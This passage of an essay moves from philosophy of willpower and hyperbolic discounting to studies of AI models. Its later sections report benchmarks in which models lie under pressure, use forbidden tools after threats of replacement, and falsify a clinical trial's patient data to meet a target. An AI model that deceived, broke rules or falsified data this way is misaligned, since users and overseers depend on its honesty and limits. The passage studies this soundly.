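Ainslie's theory may help Holton here, because it gives the drinker a motive for not reconsidering her resolution. If she reconsiders it tonight, she should expect to reconsider it tomorrow. She could make a personal rule against reconsidering and count it as a lapse whenever she starts to argue with herself. Members of Alcoholics Anonymous who refuse to bargain over a single drink may be doing something like this.

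### Holton's case against Ainslie

Holton had already questioned whether a person can tell from her present choice what she will do later. He also thinks a reasonable person would doubt both of the beliefs that Ainslie's account seems to need. One is that a smoker will quit for good if she refuses this cigarette, but the first refusal is often the easiest. The other is that she will never quit if she smokes it, but many people succeed only after several attempts.

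This objection applies if the smoker must be certain of both things, but a personal rule can work without certainty, as long as her confidence after refusing differs enough from her confidence after giving in.

One-off temptations are harder for Ainslie to explain. Holton's example is a one-night stand so unusual that it is very unlikely to happen again. If a married man turns it down, he can't be protecting a series of similar choices. Ainslie could say that the man treats it as a test of his faithfulness, or of his character in general. Some people may well think this way, but if any choice can belong to a broad enough series, it is difficult to find a case that would count against the theory.

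Holton also questions whether this view can explain why lapsing is irrational. If the morning's drinker and the evening's drinker are separate players who want different things, neither is irrational, just as two strangers can differ in their taste for wine without either being irrational. It is also unclear what the evening's player gains by bargaining for clear-headed mornings, since she will no longer exist when they arrive. Holton suggests treating the drinker as a single person who lasts through time and cares about what she will do later. Ainslie can accept this without changing his arithmetic, because the condition for keeping a personal rule depends only on how much one person values present and future rewards at one moment.

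### What she will think tomorrow

Bratman starts from such a lasting person, who makes plans and carries them out over time. In "Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention", he argues that it can be rational for her to follow a plan even though she would now rather drop it. The test is whether, when the plan is over, she would regret having abandoned it and be glad to have kept it. The drinker's resolution passes this test because she knows at eight o'clock that tomorrow she will be sorry if she drank and glad if she didn't. It can therefore be rational for her to leave the bottle alone while she still prefers the wine.

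The test doesn't favor sticking to every plan. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a billionaire who pays someone a million dollars for intending at midnight to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make the drinker ill for a day, and she keeps the money whether she drinks it or not. By the afternoon, she would gain nothing by drinking it, and she wouldn't later regret not drinking it. Bratman concludes that she has no reason to drink it, so forming an intention doesn't by itself make it rational to carry it out.

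Bratman's test depends on which choice the drinker will endorse afterward, so even a mild regret can count. Treating regret as one more drawback of drinking gives a different theory. Suppose she expects to feel regret twelve hours later, when the clear day would have begun. She discounts it hyperbolically like everything else, dividing it by 2.2. To overcome the wine's advantage of about 1.5, the regret would have to amount to at least 3.2 units of satisfaction, more than half the value of the wine. If she expected only a mild regret, she would drink.

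Bratman's best argument for ranking tomorrow's opinion above tonight's is that a planner cares how her present choice will look once the plan is over. This is reasonable, but much then depends on when the plan ends. A miser may be glad at the end of every month that she saved, and only at seventy regret that she never took a holiday. According to Ainslie, Bratman has since allowed people to redefine a resolution when they are tempted, within limits set by the fear of regret. Ainslie suggests that this fear could include a fear of losing one's ability to keep resolutions, which would bring Bratman's view much closer to his own.

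Holton's defense of keeping resolutions is narrower. He considers a young smoker who has good reason to quit soon, though today's cigarette will do her hardly any harm. Smoking today seems reasonable if she has resolved to quit next week, but unreasonable if she has resolved to quit today. It is as if she could create a reason not to smoke just by deciding to quit. Holton answers that she may reasonably refuse to reconsider her resolution, even if it would be reasonable to smoke once she had reconsidered. So a strong-willed person may be someone who would have changed her mind if she had reconsidered.

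### Preference and judgment

Suppose three women each value the wine at 6 and the clear day at 4.5, and each pours a glass. One thinks "What the heck", which is how Scott-Kakures describes the merely impulsive person. Another thinks, as she reaches for the bottle, that she would do better to leave it. The third hasn't formed an opinion about which would be better. Holton believes that people often decide without judging any option to be best, so the third case may be common. Ferrero (2012), reviewing Holton's book, describes this as a capacity to form intentions without such a judgment, or even against one.

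The same curves describe all three women, although only one of them acts against her judgment. The curves also leave out how a woman feels about her desires. One drinker may hate her craving, while another enjoys hers as part of the evening. Mele has long argued that how strongly a person wants something can differ from how highly she ranks it. If he is right, a single number for each option can't represent both.

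Evidence of preference reversals rarely shows which option people judged best. When 70 of the Amsterdam employees switched from fruit to chocolate or a salty snack, some may have decided that the snack was the better choice, while others may have taken it still believing that they should choose the fruit.

Some evidence from brain stimulation suggests that people can change what they choose without changing their minds about what it is worth. Ainslie describes an experiment by Figner and colleagues in which magnetic pulses disrupted a region at the front of the brain that is active during self-control. Participants then chose the smaller-sooner reward (SS) more often, but the value they gave to each option stayed the same. Cho and colleagues found that stimulating the same region made people choose the larger-later reward (LL) more often, again without changing their valuations. Ainslie also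 cites contrary evidence from a study by Hare and colleagues. Moreover, a choice made under magnetic stimulation may not be much like an ordinary lapse.

The best defense of the model draws on Scott-Kakures's observation that even as Cheever reached for the whiskey, he probably preferred a future of sober days to a future of drunken ones. Similarly, the woman with the monthly pairs would choose LL if she had to make one choice for all eleven pairs, but she would rather take SS today and LL every time after that. Her preferences therefore conflict at a single moment, not just between one day and another. If her better judgment is the choice she would make for the whole series, she acts against it when she takes SS today.

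This defense doesn't need Ainslie's further claim that judgments of value are really personal rules, but it works only for some rewards. If LL were 60 instead of 100, she would prefer SS for a series of any realistic length. She might still believe that waiting is better, because 60 is more than 50 and she sees no good reason to care about ten days. That belief can't come from adding up the discounted rewards.

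Ainslie could also reply that people usually try out a choice several times in their heads before acting, and that the result varies from one trial to the next. The feeling of wanting the wine while judging it worse might then come from switching rapidly between the two options. That sounds right for someone who keeps wavering, but it doesn't fit someone who calmly says throughout the evening that she shouldn't be drinking.

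Researchers could find out more by asking people which option they want and which they think would be better, once in the morning and again just before the choice. If both answers changed, people would have changed their minds. If only what they wanted changed, hyperbolic discounting could explain why they came to want the option they thought was worse, but we would still need another explanation for their judgment.

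### Does resolve always take effort?

We would expect a person to feel a struggle when her desire changes but her resolution holds. Holton thinks Ainslie can't account for this. If willpower were just a stronger desire outweighing a weaker one, keeping a resolution should feel like choosing between two good dishes on a menu. That can be difficult too, but few people feel ashamed of passing over a dish, as they might of breaking a resolution.

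Holton concludes that willpower is a separate faculty, rather like a muscle. He relies partly on an experiment in which people who made themselves eat radishes instead of chocolate gave up sooner on puzzles afterward. Ainslie reports that later attempts to repeat such findings, with better controls for bias, have found a small effect or none, although some researchers dispute the methods. Holton had already admitted that these experiments don't show that willpower works by preventing reconsideration.

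He also notes that bad moods make dieters want to eat more but tend to make other people want to eat less. He infers that a bad mood weakens the resolution rather than strengthening the desire for food. This evidence is more interesting because it suggests that a person could lapse without the food becoming more attractive to her. But dieters may differ from other people in other ways, and some may be dieting because they already eat when they are unhappy.

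Ainslie now says that what people call willpower covers two processes, resolve and suppression. In resolve, a person treats the present choice as a test case for many others. In suppression, she keeps her attention off the temptation or holds down her desire for it. Ainslie compares the person to a legislature in which one group wants to keep its unpopular measure from being voted down. Resolve is like attaching the measure to a larger and more popular bill, and suppression is like holding the floor and refusing to let opponents speak.

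Ainslie defines effort as the reward a person loses by using one of these methods, apart from what she loses by passing up the temptation. If the drinker spends dinner watching her own hands and can't enjoy the conversation, the lost enjoyment counts as effort, but the 1.5 or so that she gives up by refusing the wine doesn't. Suppression always takes effort, in his view, because it keeps her mind from more rewarding things. Resolve can become effortless once she is sure that she won't give in. It takes effort when she has a fairly good excuse and must argue with herself about whether tonight is an exception. This partly answers Holton's complaint about struggle, though a person may also struggle when she has no excuse.

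Ainslie's examples of effortless resolve are Orthodox Jews who don't smoke on the Sabbath and flight attendants who don't smoke during flights. Both groups reported strong urges at other times. The flight attendants are a poor example, because a ban enforced by an airline leaves them little to resolve. Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, reject both cases. They say that a smoker who feels no urge has no temptation to resist, so he is acting from habit rather than willpower, though he may have formed the habit through resolve.

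Massin and Gauchot also argue from Ainslie's definitions that resolve takes effort. To use resolve, a person must see the present choice as an instance of a general pattern. This requires abstract thinking, which always has some cost, and Ainslie defines such costs as effort. The argument is valid but may prove very little, because a practiced smoker needs no more than a moment to recognize that a cigarette on Saturday is forbidden, and he may lose no noticeable reward by doing so.

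Massin and Gauchot seem right that someone with no urge isn't resisting anything, but his habit may or may not still depend on a rule. Ainslie distinguishes routine habits, such as getting dressed in a certain order, from good habits, such as running every morning. Someone can dress in a different order for a week without consequences. But if she skips her run a few times for no good reason, she may stop running altogether. When a storm gives her an excuse to skip it, she feels a rush of pleasure. By this test, the smoker who feels no urge on the Sabbath has a good habit if one or two unexcused cigarettes would bring back his urges on later Sabbaths. Massin and Gauchot reply that a habit can depend on willpower without being a form of it. That seems fair, though at that point they and Ainslie disagree mostly about words.

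A theory based on delay alone doesn't easily explain the Sabbath smokers. Their cigarettes are as close on Saturday as on Friday, so a fixed discount curve would predict the same temptation on both days. If the urge disappears when a person is certain that he won't smoke, then a nearby cigarette reverses his preference only when he thinks he might smoke it.

Ross (2021), in *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?*, agrees with Ainslie that resolve can be effortless. He used to struggle every night over a third glass of wine, and now he stops at two without thinking. But he doubts that delay is the main problem resolve has to solve. Animals in the wild rarely choose between options that differ only in timing. A bee may prefer a safe patch of flowers nearby to a richer one over the hill because she might meet a wasp at the farther patch, not because of the wait. Even in a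 laboratory, a mouse that keeps close to the wall of its cage evidently hasn't learned that there are no predators.

Ross argues that people have learned from their cultures how to turn vague uncertainty into risks they can estimate, and how to govern one another by rules. They can then give themselves orders as a boss would. Uncertainty doesn't explain the drinker's temptation well, because she knows what the wine and the next morning will be like. But Ross may be right that resolve doesn't depend on hyperbolic discounting. If a bad day at work made the wine more tempting tonight, and the drinker expected to prefer sobriety on most other evenings, she could keep her rule to protect those evenings, whatever the shape of her discount curve.

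## Whether language models discount delayed rewards

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to produce text from large amounts of human writing. Researchers can ask a model the same questions they ask people, such as whether it would take $100 now or $120 in a year, and fit a discount function to its answers. In at least one study, the answers fell close to a hyperbola. Whether the model resembles the drinker depends on what produces the curve and whether the curve predicts what the model does outside a questionnaire.

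### The discount factor in training

Discounting also has a technical meaning in AI. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to collect more of them. Many versions of the method maximize the sum

r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Engineers choose γ, the discount factor, as a setting for the training. If they set it to 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. This is exponential discounting with γ in place of δ, so a program that maximizes the sum has no reason to drop a plan merely because some reward has come close.

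Engineers can also build in a hyperbola. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), William Fedus and colleagues had programs that play Atari video games learn the value of their actions under many discount factors at once. Averaging over those factors gives

∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1 + kt)

which is Sozou's result in another form. Learning about several horizons together often improved the programs' play.

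γ is a poor predictor of how a language model will answer a question about money, because a step in its training is typically a fragment of a word or an action in a task, not a month. Suppose that training rewards a model for good financial advice. The reward comes when the answer is finished, whether the model recommended $100 now or $120 in a year, so γ doesn't favor either recommendation. Researchers use "time preference" to mean a pattern in a trained model's choices, which they have to measure separately.

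### Fitting a curve to the answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between $1,000 immediately and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after one to sixty months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that a model treated as equal to $1,000 now.

For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, a hyperbola passed close to the resulting points and an exponential curve did not. As models got larger, the hyperbola fitted better and the exponential fitted worse. Mazeika and colleagues infer that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of the curve can't establish that. A reward five years away keeps a thirteenth of its value under a hyperbola with a k of 0.2 a month, but less than a hundredth under one with a k of 2.

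The trend with size should also be treated with some caution, because the main analysis left out models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve. Subadditive discounting could also produce the same bend, since the smaller, sooner reward was always immediate.

The kind of error that Enke and colleagues found in people's answers seems a less likely cause. More capable models would probably make fewer such errors and so look less hyperbolic, but they tended to look more hyperbolic.

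Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, had models choose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. They asked each question twenty times, reversing the order of the options half the time, and found the yearly interest rate that best matched each model's choices. Across 16 models, the rates ranged from 3.8 percent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

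These rates look like returns on ordinary savings and investments, whereas Halevy's students wanted more than 500 percent a year. A model that chooses for a user may be giving conventional financial advice. Most of these models could do the arithmetic. When Fish and colleagues told 15 of them which interest rate to apply, the models chose correctly at least 94 percent of the time.

The answers were also fairly steady. The 16 models scored between 0.75 and 0.98 on a measure of consistency, where 1 means that all of a model's choices matched its best-fitting discount rate, and newer models tended to score higher. Giving the user any of 36 names had no significant effect on the rates. But a single rate per model can't show whether the model discounts hyperbolically or exponentially.

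### Patience or insensitivity to dates

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models Kirby's questionnaire for people, which has 27 choices between money now and more money later. People typically have a k of about 0.013 a day on this questionnaire. The models' k was below 0.005, three to eight times lower.

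A person with a k of 0.013 would want about $575 in a year instead of $100 now. Dividing k by three to eight would lower that to roughly $160 to $260. The models in Fish and colleagues' study would have accepted between $104 and $112. Both sets of models were patient by human standards, but the amounts are so far apart that it makes little sense to speak of a single discount rate for language models in general. The choice of models and the wording of the questions may each explain some of the gap.

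Having models write out their reasoning before answering didn't have a consistent effect either. It made a model with four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) more biased toward the present, but made one with eight billion more patient.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) varied the time between two payments and the premium for waiting, and estimated how each affected the chance that a model would choose the later payment. Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, required a smaller premium for longer waits, which no ordinary discount function, exponential or hyperbolic, allows. The larger Qwen3-8B required a larger premium for longer waits, but it discounted only weakly over short delays, where a hyperbola should be steepest.

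A low k could therefore mean that a model is patient, or that the delay has little influence on its answer. In a relevant test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models either $20,000 in six months or a sum between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years, and added a deadline. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but a later version of Qwen3-4B still chose the ten-year payment about half the time. Its answer depended mainly on the order of the two options, and the size of the later sum made almost no difference.

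Without a deadline, the same model kept its preference when the order changed. So a model can answer the standard question consistently and still fail to use the dates sensibly. Of the 29 other models that took the deadline test, only leading commercial ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, were right at least 95 percent of the time. Some of the smaller commercial models did so by following a crude rule that failed for longer deadlines.

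The small model's choices weren't just noise, though. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found groups of internal components whose activity affected which option the model chose. In that activity, time horizons were arranged roughly in order from seconds to centuries. Adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the activity of one layer made the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one about 3.4 times as high. This is good evidence that something inside the model represents time and can influence its choices, but it doesn't show that the model values a reward less because it is delayed.

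### Imitating impatient people

Models learn from text that includes decades of research, textbooks and magazine articles on discounting. A model that has learned to predict such text could give hyperbolic answers even if delay doesn't affect what it pursues in other tasks. This would also explain why the hyperbola fits larger models' answers better, since larger models generally reproduce human writing more accurately.

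In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models a list of eight choices between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents to 13 in one-cent steps down the list. Each model had to name the first question at which it would wait for the later payment, and then explain its answer.

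At 11.4 percent a year, the highest rate that Fish and colleagues measured, a three-week delay reduces the reward's value by less than a fifth of a cent. A model that discounted at that rate should choose to wait from the second question on, when waiting first earns an extra cent. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did not choose to wait until the seventh question, when waiting earned six extra cents.

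When the experimenters asked the DeepSeek model how it had arrived at this, it replied that it had no preferences, no sense of time and no use for money. It cited Laibson's work on hyperbolic discounting and concluded, "I simulated what a likely human response would be." A Qwen3 model also mentioned hyperbolic discounting and called its answer a plausible human pattern. When the experimenters repeated the questions, the DeepSeek model switched at question five instead of seven, and the Qwen3 model at question four instead of five.

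These statements are weaker evidence than they seem. A model generates its explanation after the choice, and the explanation may not describe what produced the choice. DeepSeek's explanation also doesn't fit the theory it cites. Both payments were at least a week away, so β cancels in Laibson's β-δ model, which gives a reason to be more patient, not less. The explanations do show that the models can connect this kind of question with the research on it.

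The effects of role-playing support the imitation account somewhat better. DeepSeek's reasoning model and xAI's Grok-3 mini favored the later payment when the prompt cast them as a finance minister and the sooner one when it described a national disaster, as one would expect if they were writing the answer that suits the character. But most of the twelve models didn't respond this way. GPT-4o gave scattered answers to the same question and, if anything, discounted more steeply when the prompt told it to be future-oriented, although its answers about $1,000 followed a hyperbola closely.

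If models simply imitated the average participant, they would also have a k similar to people's, but Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a much lower one. The imitation account could still be right if models blend the financial advice and the psychology they were trained on, but then almost any k could count as an imitation of somebody.

For a more direct test, researchers could train two small models on the same text, with everything about discounting removed from one copy, and compare the models' discount curves. They could also prompt a model with a made-up research summary reporting that people discount at a constant rate, and see whether its answers become exponential.

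If a model discounts delayed rewards because it is imitating impatient people, we have less reason to expect the same curve in a task that doesn't resemble a psychology experiment. Its choices could still do harm, since a model that imitated an impatient person while managing someone's savings would still spend the savings.

### From answers to actions

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested whether the preferences that models express in questionnaires predict what they do in games. Three models were given fifteen sets of choices designed to measure how much weight each model put on its own payoff, other people's payoffs, equality and the environment. The models also played three games of one to five rounds with a scripted partner. In the first, players could pay into a common fund. In the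 second, they could contribute to prevent a shared loss. In the third, they drew on a resource that could run out.

The preferences estimated from the questionnaires did not consistently predict how the models played. Estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others, so the models' behavior had some stable pattern that the questionnaires did not capture. None of the fifteen sets measured time preference. A questionnaire about delay might do better, but that isn't safe to assume, because fitted curves have been poor at predicting when individual people will switch.

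To describe the play, Abels and colleagues estimate a discount factor for later rounds and, separately, the chance that a model considers only the current round. The difference matters because a player that occasionally fails to look ahead will sometimes abandon a good plan. This looks like a broken resolution, but it can happen even if the player values every round equally and its value curves never cross. Abels and colleagues also mention a 2026 study by Cook and colleagues that inferred discounting from how models search for a job over several steps, which is closer to a choice made during a task than a question about $1,000 is.

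Most of these measurements of time preference ask for a single choice about hypothetical money. Hypothetical money is a doubtful stand-in for consumption even in studies of people, and a model cannot consume anything. The designs also don't test for hyperbolic discounting by comparing choices between the same two payments when both are near and when both are further away. Mazeika and colleagues and Fish and colleagues always made the sooner payment immediate, and Mazyaki and colleagues always put it a week away. Tak and colleagues estimated only the effects of the gap between the payments and the premium for waiting, so they assumed that the delay before the sooner payment makes no difference.

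Adding the same delay to both payments would be an easy test, but it is close to the standard textbook illustration of hyperbolic discounting. A model might become more patient when both payments are further away just because its training text says that people do.

A better test would bring a reward closer during a task that looks nothing like the textbook case. Suppose an experimenter tells a model to earn as many points as it can in 200 steps. At step 100 it can stop and take 50 points, or continue and get 100 points at step 150. The experimenter records its intention at steps 1, 50 and 99, without giving it any new information, and then lets it choose. A second version could let the model disable the stopping option early on, as Ainslie let his pigeons peck a key that blocked the temptation.

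The experimenter would also need a control, because models can lose track of instructions in a long task. In the control, the model would work through the same number of steps, but the stopping option would stay 100 steps away. If the model abandoned its plan equally often in both versions, the nearness of the reward would not be the cause.

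## Whether deception under reward or threat resembles a preference reversal

A language model may answer a question truthfully in one conversation and falsely in another, where the prompt offers a reward for the false answer or threatens a penalty for the true one. This looks a little like the drinker's broken resolution. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn gave an early demonstration of such deception in *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023). Researchers have since measured how often dozens of models lie or break rules when a prompt gives them a reason to.

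For the comparison with the drinker to hold, deceiving has to be the smaller-sooner reward (SS) and honesty the larger-later one (LL). An experiment would then have to find that:

- while the payoff from deceiving is still distant, the model chooses honesty over deception, with the same two options it will face later
- it switches to deception as the payoff gets closer, although the payoff is no larger and the model has learned nothing new about it
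- it goes back to choosing honesty when the payoff is distant again
- it is more honest when it treats the present choice as a precedent for others

Ainslie and Herrnstein's pigeons presumably had preference reversals without being sensitive to precedent, and a model could too. If a model were sensitive to precedent, that would suggest it also had something like a personal rule.

For a preference reversal to occur, the reward for honesty (LL) must also be larger and come later than the reward for deception (SS). It could be the trust of a user who later checks the model's figures. If honesty brings no reward, a model that pursues reward will plan to deceive however far off the reward is, so it has no better plan to abandon. A model might value honesty for its own sake, but it would get that value as soon as it told the truth. With no delay between the two rewards, their values would rise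 in proportion as they approached, and neither could overtake the other.

### How researchers put models under pressure

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared what models state under pressure with what they state when nothing depends on the answer. They collected 1,500 prompts that gave a model a reason to assert something false, for example in a press statement. They also asked the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms and, for yes-or-no facts, added two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agreed, the researchers treated them as the model's belief. They counted a statement under pressure as a lie if it contradicted this belief, but not if it merely repeated a mistaken belief.

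They tested 30 models, all from early 2025 or before. Among the ten whose rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, on 26.6 percent of the prompts, GPT-4o lied on 44.5 percent, and Grok 2 lied most, on 63 percent. Another model classified the answers, and its labels matched the researchers' own on 86 percent of 150 examples they labeled by hand.

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave models a task and two tools for completing it. The instructions said that both tools would achieve the same result, but forbade one and described the harm it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, with a message that the fault lay in the system, not in the model's request. The model then received up to twelve messages, each applying more pressure than the last. There were six kinds of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, weaker oversight, offers of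 influence and threats to the model itself. The threats ranged from rumors that the company might replace the model to warnings that replacement was imminent.

Before any pressure, the twelve models used the forbidden tool in an average of 18.6 percent of scenarios. By the end of the twelve messages, they had used it in 46.9 percent. OpenAI's o3 rose from 2.2 to 10.5 percent, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 3.7 to 77.8 percent. Using the tool broke a rule but didn't necessarily deceive anyone, so these figures are only indirect evidence about honesty.

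The most recent results come from Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, which now covers models released in 2026. They gave models control of files and programs in 40 simulated workplaces, along with ethical rules and a performance target. In one case, a model had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualified. The other 25 had a laboratory value of 10.5, above the limit of 10. MiniMax-M2.7 called these values probable data entry errors and replaced them with invented ones between 5.1 and 7.5.

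Each of twelve models went through every workplace twice, once with the target worded more forcefully and once less forcefully. A panel of four models judged whether each run contained a deliberate violation. The panel found violations in none of Claude Opus 4.7's 80 runs, 21.2 percent of GPT-5.5's runs, and 62.8 percent of Grok 4.20's.

### Was there an earlier preference for honesty?

The neutral questions in MASK measure what a model treats as true, not whether it would choose to say so when lying is rewarded. A drinker who says at breakfast that wine gives her headaches has not resolved to abstain. Sehwag and colleagues' models likewise said correctly, in more than 99 percent of cases, that the rules did not allow the forbidden tool. The researchers would have learned more about the models' preferences by asking what they would do if the safe tool kept failing.

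The models' refusals are closer to an earlier choice. A model could declare that it was giving up on the task, and it would then receive the next pressure message. GPT-4o gave up at about half of the pressure levels, yet it used the forbidden tool at some point in 46 percent of scenarios. In some of these it may have refused first and given in later, as the drinker does, but we can't tell how often from the averages.

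Ren and colleagues also measured how much models valued honesty by having them choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report. Models that valued honesty more tended to lie less, with a correlation of about −0.5 in the weaker of two analyses. But this correlation compares different models, and the pressure prompts don't include returning a wallet as an option, so it doesn't establish that any model preferred honesty in a particular case and then abandoned it.

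### Nearness, size and new information

Only the deadline messages in PropensityBench brought an event closer in time. Over the series of messages, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour, but the share of operations the company stood to lose also rose from under 5 percent to over 95 percent. A model that gave in could have been responding to the larger loss rather than the closer deadline.

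Deadlines weren't especially effective either. They led models to use the forbidden tool in 46.4 percent of scenarios, compared with 49 percent for financial losses, 45.3 percent for threats to the model and 42.8 percent for offers of influence. If nearness in time had a special effect, deadlines would probably have produced a clearly higher rate than the other pressures.

Many models also seemed to need very little pressure to fail. On average, 35 percent of a model's failures came before any pressure, 23 percent after the mildest message and 10 percent after the next one. These figures can't rule out an effect of nearness, because they combine all six kinds of pressure and the most easily swayed cases drop out at the start.

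The increase from 18.6 to 46.9 percent is also hard to interpret because it compares one round of work with as many as thirteen, which gave a model more chances to use the forbidden tool. GPT-4o used it in 4.7 percent of scenarios before any pressure. At the same risk in each of thirteen rounds, it would have reached 46.5 percent, close to the 46.1 percent that Sehwag and colleagues recorded. The match is partly luck, because GPT-4o used the tool more often right after the mildest message than in any other round. The same calculation gives only 39 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, less than its recorded rate, so something beyond the extra chances affected it. A control group that received twelve neutral messages would separate the effect of pressure from the effect of extra chances.

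The models also learned something new, which can change a plan without reversing a preference, as when a commuter who planned to take the bus walks because it doesn't come. They started with two tools that supposedly did the same job, then found that the safe one failed every time. The model in the clinical trial discovered only after screening the patients that it couldn't reach 50 honestly.

Ren and colleagues controlled better for new information by avoiding prompts that claimed to offer fresh evidence about the fact in question. But none of their comparisons varied how soon the benefit of lying would arrive.

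### After the pressure has gone

Some of the results resemble the drinker's regret the next morning. After GPT-4o had answered the pressure prompts, Ren and colleagues took it out of the role it had been playing and asked about its previous answer. Its replies matched the researchers' own verdicts on whether it had lied in 83.6 percent of cases. (This counts honest answers as well as lies, so it isn't the share of lies that GPT-4o admitted.)

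Li and colleagues had each model judge its own runs in a separate session. The models condemned 247 of the 298 runs in which the panel found a violation. The share ranged from 61 percent for OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b to 96 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max-Preview.

In both experiments, the payoff had gone rather than become distant again. A model acting as judge has no target to meet and is told to look for violations. To find out whether a preference for honesty returns, researchers would have to offer the same payoff again at a later date and ask the model to choose. PropensityBench can't provide this evidence because each run stops as soon as the model uses the forbidden tool.

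| Experiment | Earlier choice of honesty | Nearness varied alone | Return to honesty | Effect of precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Not tested; neutral questions measured belief | No | Admissions after the pressure ended | Not tested |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Possibly, when a model gave up before giving in | No; deadlines and losses changed together | Not tested | Not tested |
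| Li and colleagues | Not tested | No | Condemned its own runs as a judge | Not tested |

The honest option also lacked a larger, later reward. The safe tool never worked, and the 30 honest invitations missed the target. These experiments tested whether models keep to a rule when they can succeed only by breaking it. That matters for safety, but it is not a choice between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one.

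### Other explanations for the deception

The simplest alternative is that the pressure made deceiving more rewarding. A clerk who refuses a $10 bribe and takes a $10,000 one may have had the same preferences throughout. This explanation fits the overall increase in PropensityBench, but Li and colleagues' two wordings had less effect than one would expect. One prompt only mentioned that passing a check would give a paper a good chance of acceptance, while the other told the model to ensure that the result was statistically significant.

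Li and colleagues could compare 473 pairs of runs. In 393 of them the wording made no difference, in 50 the model broke the rules only under the forceful wording, and in 30 only under the milder one. GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 25 percent of runs under the milder wording and 17.5 percent under the forceful wording. Li and colleagues suggest that an explicit demand can trigger refusals the model learned in training.

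Another explanation is that the prompt casts the model in a different role. A model writing as a press officer may say what a press officer would say, without any change in what it would choose elsewhere. The best evidence comes from two of Li and colleagues' workplaces, where models had to do nearly identical work, checking whether experimental data met statistical thresholds and then writing a report. Models manipulated the data in 66.7 percent of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5 percent when it was for the renewal of a research grant, though neither payoff was obviously closer in time. This is only one pair of workplaces, and Li and colleagues noticed the contrast after seeing the results, but the difference is too large to ignore.

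The games run by Abels and colleagues offer some support for this explanation. They assigned models 24 personas with different priorities, and the preferences they inferred from the models' play broadly followed the personas. But it is easy to find a role that explains deception after it has happened, much as it is easy to find an excuse for a lapse. To test the explanation, an experimenter has to predict, before running the models, which roles will produce deception.

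Training may also have rewarded the behavior. If a model received credit for finishing tasks and its graders sometimes missed a falsified record, training would have strengthened falsification. The models Li and colleagues tested faced the same 40 workplaces and ranged from no violations to violations in most runs. The violation rate rose from 6.3 percent for GPT-5.1 to 21.2 percent for GPT-5.5, and from 40 percent for Grok 4.1 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20. Differences in how developers built and trained the models must explain much of this. But the researchers did not observe the training, which could have changed how steeply a model discounts, among other things.

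PropensityBench suggests more clearly that training taught OpenAI's o4-mini to avoid alarming words more than the harm they stood for. Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names but left the warnings about the consequences unchanged. For example, a name about forcing an escalation of privileges became one about enabling direct access. The model then used the forbidden tools in 59.3 percent of scenarios, up from 15.8 percent.

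Finally, the model's statements in favor of honesty may never have guided its behavior. A model that correctly says a tool is off limits may be like Holton's meat-eater, who never intended to act on his conviction. Abels and colleagues' finding that questionnaires don't consistently predict play also supports this possibility.

Taken literally, though, this is too strong. Without pressure, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 used the forbidden tool in less than 4 percent of scenarios, so their behavior did match what they said about the rule. The correlation between valuing honesty and lying less also suggests some connection between values and behavior. It seems more likely that a stated rule affects a model's choices but the task can override it, which is compatible with a preference reversal but isn't evidence of one.

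### Could a model without memory have a personal rule?

A personal rule restrains the drinker partly because she expects to remember tonight's choice tomorrow. A language model without memory starts each conversation from the same parameters, with no record of the others. Each conversation is like an evening the drinker won't remember, and in Bénabou and Tirole's model, a lapse on such an evening wouldn't lower her confidence in her willpower.

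However, many runs of one model choose alike. Li and colleagues set their models to produce the most probable response at each step, so two runs that start from the same prompt should behave almost identically, and a lie in one is strong evidence of a lie in the other. In the formula for keeping a rule, the gap between p_keep and p_lapse would be close to one, which is wider than it is for most drinkers.

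It is less clear why this evidence should matter to a model choosing in a single run. Holton's comparison with Newcomb's problem fits a model without memory better than it fits the drinker, because one run can't influence another. If the model treats the choices in other runs as fixed, it gains by deceiving whatever those choices are. Precedent gives it a reason to be honest only if it treats its own choice as evidence of what it does in the other runs.

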